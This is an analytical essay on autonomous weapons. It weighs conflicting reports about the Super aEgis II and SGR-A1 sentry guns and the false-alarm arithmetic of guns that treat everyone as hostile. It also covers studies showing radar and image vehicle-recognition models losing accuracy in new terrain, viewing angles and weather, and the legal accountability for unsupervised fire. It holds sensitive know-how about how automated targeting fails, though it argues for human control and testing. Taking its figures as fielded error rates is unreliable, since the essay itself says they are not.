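The South Korean company DODAAM completed the Super aEgis II in 2010. Its cameras can supposedly detect a person 3 km away by day and 2.2 km away at night. It was originally designed to carry out the whole engagement on its own, including a spoken warning to the intruder. Like the other two models, it recognises people mainly by heat and motion, so it cannot tell civilians from soldiers. It can reportedly sense explosives under a person's outer clothing, and DODAAM was working on software to recognise uniforms.

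Prospective buyers of DODAAM's Super aEgis II worried that the gun might make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DODAAM responded with three modes, in which an operator unlocks the gun with a password and fires it, supervises it and can override it, or leaves it to work unsupervised. According to the company, every user at the time had chosen to have an operator fire the gun. Army Guide's equipment listing, *Super aEgis II Robot*, includes "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety" but doesn't report how customers used the gun.

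The buyers wanted a person to fire the gun even though it could reportedly fire alone. Their choice is a reason not to treat a weapon's ability to fire alone as proof that it is fit to do so. It does not prove that the gun was unreliable, since the buyers may also have feared bad publicity.

Reports conflict on whether Samsung's SGR-A1 sentry gun could fire without waiting for human approval. Velez-Green (2015), in *The South Korean Sentry*, an essay that defends automatic border guns, considers the reports that it could do so under supervision reliable. He cites the leader of the Samsung team, who said in 2007 that a human should make the ultimate decision to shoot, and infers that the robot must have been able to make it. That inference is weak, because saying that a human should decide doesn't imply that the robot could. His better evidence is a California Polytechnic State University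 report for the US Office of Naval Research, which he says confirms an autonomous function. A Samsung spokesman denied this in 2010, saying that the robots could not fire automatically. Boulanin and Verbruggen describe a gun that alerts an operator, who then takes control.

The sources also disagree about where the SGR-A1 served. Velez-Green writes that South Korea reportedly tested it in 2010 in the demilitarized zone (DMZ) between the two Koreas, and that several units were in operation. According to Boulanin and Verbruggen, South Korea never fielded the gun there because the 1953 armistice bars such weapons from the zone. They say it was used experimentally in Afghanistan and Iraq and had been retired by 2017. Some reports may have used "DMZ" loosely for the fortified strip beside the zone. None of these accounts documents either gun selecting and shooting a person by itself.

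Velez-Green's case for automatic fire depends on a controlled zone. He writes that Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 gun to treat any human in the DMZ as an enemy, which he considers reasonable because civilians cannot get in. He would not use such a gun on the border between the United States and Mexico, where most people who cross pose no military threat.

Innocent people live in and cross the Korean Demilitarized Zone. It contains a South Korean village, Daeseong-dong, and North Korean soldiers have defected across it on foot. A gun that treats everyone as hostile has a false-alarm rate of 100%, so its accuracy depends entirely on who enters. If three defectors and one armed infiltrator crossed its field of fire in a year, three of its four engagements would be wrong. Keeping most people out does not improve accuracy much if attackers are rarer than innocent visitors.

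A sentry gun also has less need to fire automatically. The Super aEgis II can supposedly detect a person 3 km away, and someone walking at 1.5 m/s would take 33 minutes to cover that distance. An operator could use that time to look, call out and ask for advice. Velez-Green argues that snipers leave operators only a split second to respond, and that waves of attackers could overwhelm operators who are watching several guns. These exceptions justify automatic fire during an attack, but not leaving a gun to guard an area unsupervised all night.

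### How vehicle recognition fares in new surroundings

Vehicles are harder to identify than missiles but easier than people. A tank has a distinctive shape and rarely belongs to a civilian, but a lorry may serve either side or neither. Manufacturers claim high reliability for some large military targets. Boulanin and Verbruggen report Kongsberg's claim that its Naval Strike Missile, which compares a ship's heat image with a stored library of shapes, has "close to zero probability" of inadvertently attacking a civilian ship. This is plausible for large ships at sea, but it is the manufacturer's claim, not a published test result.

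On land the surroundings vary much more. Distribution shift is a mismatch between the data a system learned from and the conditions it meets later. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a car designed for American roads and imported to Britain, where the traffic, weather and road layout differ.

Shaya (2026), in *How Much of SAR Vehicle Recognition Is the Vehicle?*, measured this effect in radar images of the ground. A neural network correctly identified 99.1% of the test images in MSTAR, the standard collection of such images, which shows ten types of military vehicle. Shaya then blanked out the vehicles, left only a narrow frame of background, and trained and tested the network again. It still scored 73.3%, against 10% for guessing. A high score on this test therefore does not prove that a network has learned to recognise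 the vehicles.

A newer collection of images shows 40 models of civilian vehicle in several kinds of terrain. Shaya trained a network on two simple scenes, where it identified the vehicle in 96.8% of the images held back for checking. In new factory, urban and woodland scenes, it identified only 22.8%. Hiding the background raised this to 30.8%, so the unfamiliar surroundings caused some of the errors. They did not explain the whole drop, because a network given only the vehicles had scored 94.7% in the original scenes.

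Changing the radar's viewing angle also reduced accuracy. The networks averaged 57% when the test angle was 15 degrees from the nearest angle in the training images, 39% at 30 degrees, and 26% at 45 degrees.

Adding training images of some vehicle types could make networks worse at identifying others. At the 45-degree gap, networks identified 22.4% of vehicles when they had no training images of any type from the test angle. When they had such images for most types, accuracy on the missing types fell to 9.0%, because the networks mostly labelled them as one of the types with images from that angle. If an army had many images of enemy tanks but few of local farm machinery, its networks could similarly label tractors as tanks.

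These figures are not the error rates of a fielded weapon. Telling 40 civilian models apart is harder than telling a tank from a car, and a military programme could train on far more than two scenes. The study is also a preprint by one author. Still, the conditions it varied are realistic. *Fifty Years of SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2025), a review of the field, says a good system must handle unseen imaging conditions, new types of target and electronic jamming, among other things.

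Image-recognition models can become much less accurate when part of a photograph is hidden. In *Occlusion Robustness of CLIP for Military Vehicle Classification*, van Woerden, Burghouts and colleagues (2025) at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, tested models on 18 types of military vehicle. One model correctly identified the vehicle in 81.0% of unobstructed images. Its accuracy fell by 21.6 percentage points when simulated vertical bars hid about 80% of each image, and by 60.2 points when simulated rain hid the same share.

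Extra training did not solve the problem. Retraining the last layer of another model on these vehicles raised its accuracy on clear images from 55.6% to 88.0%, but barely improved its accuracy in simulated snow. Averaged over all amounts of snow, the model kept 54% of its clear-image accuracy before retraining and 36% after, which works out to an accuracy in snow of about 30% before and 32% after. A trial in good weather would have shown only the large improvement.

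The largest model in the study did much better, averaging about 63% in snow, so progress in general image recognition may reduce the problem. The study simulated snow with small grey dots, and the averages include images that the dots covered almost completely, so real winter conditions could be easier. Because all the test vehicles were military, the study did not measure how often a model would mistake a civilian vehicle for a tank.

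Federico Borsari, writing for the think tank CEPA, expects autonomous targeting to stay confined to missions with plenty of reliable training data, military targets that are easy to tell apart from civilian ones, and limited risk to bystanders. The recent results support him. Success against missiles may extend to warships at sea or to tanks in a desert that civilians have left, but it does not extend to vehicles in an unfamiliar town without tests in similar towns.

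### Lawful use and someone to answer for it

Boulanin and Verbruggen report that lawyers disagree about whether a sentry gun could lawfully fire unsupervised. Some argue that this is always unlawful because the gun cannot distinguish civilians from soldiers or judge proportionality. Others would accept it where nobody could reasonably expect civilians to be present and the circumstances make force proportionate, such as in the DMZ.

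The second position is more convincing for weapons that fire at objects, because a commander can often establish beforehand that nothing else in the area will match the target profile. For weapons that fire at people, keeping to areas without civilians is not enough, since an enemy soldier may surrender there. The SGR-A1 could reportedly recognise raised arms, but this would protect only soldiers who knew the gesture and were able to make it, which excludes anyone unconscious or holding up a wounded friend.

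A force can formally keep someone answerable for a weapon's engagements without requiring a person to approve each shot. It can name the officer who activates the weapon, record the area, duration and permitted targets, and keep the logs. But holding the officer responsible for a wrong engagement is fair only if he or she could have known how likely one was.

The weapon's confidence in its labels may not show whether they are reliable. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) examines methods that estimate a radar detector's accuracy by averaging its confidence, without checking its answers against the correct ones. These methods tend to overestimate accuracy when conditions change, so an officer could see a high estimate just as the weapon became unreliable.

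Suppose a maker reports 97% accuracy from trials in open country, and an officer sends the weapon into a town, where it attacks a bus. The maker can blame the officer for using it in the wrong place, and the officer can blame the maker for not saying how far its accuracy would fall there. To prevent this, a force would have to test the weapon in each kind of setting, tell officers the results and forbid its use anywhere else. A navy can come fairly close to meeting these conditions with a gun that fires at missiles over open sea. An army would find this much harder with a weapon that searches towns, because an enemy can change what its sensors detect after the tests.
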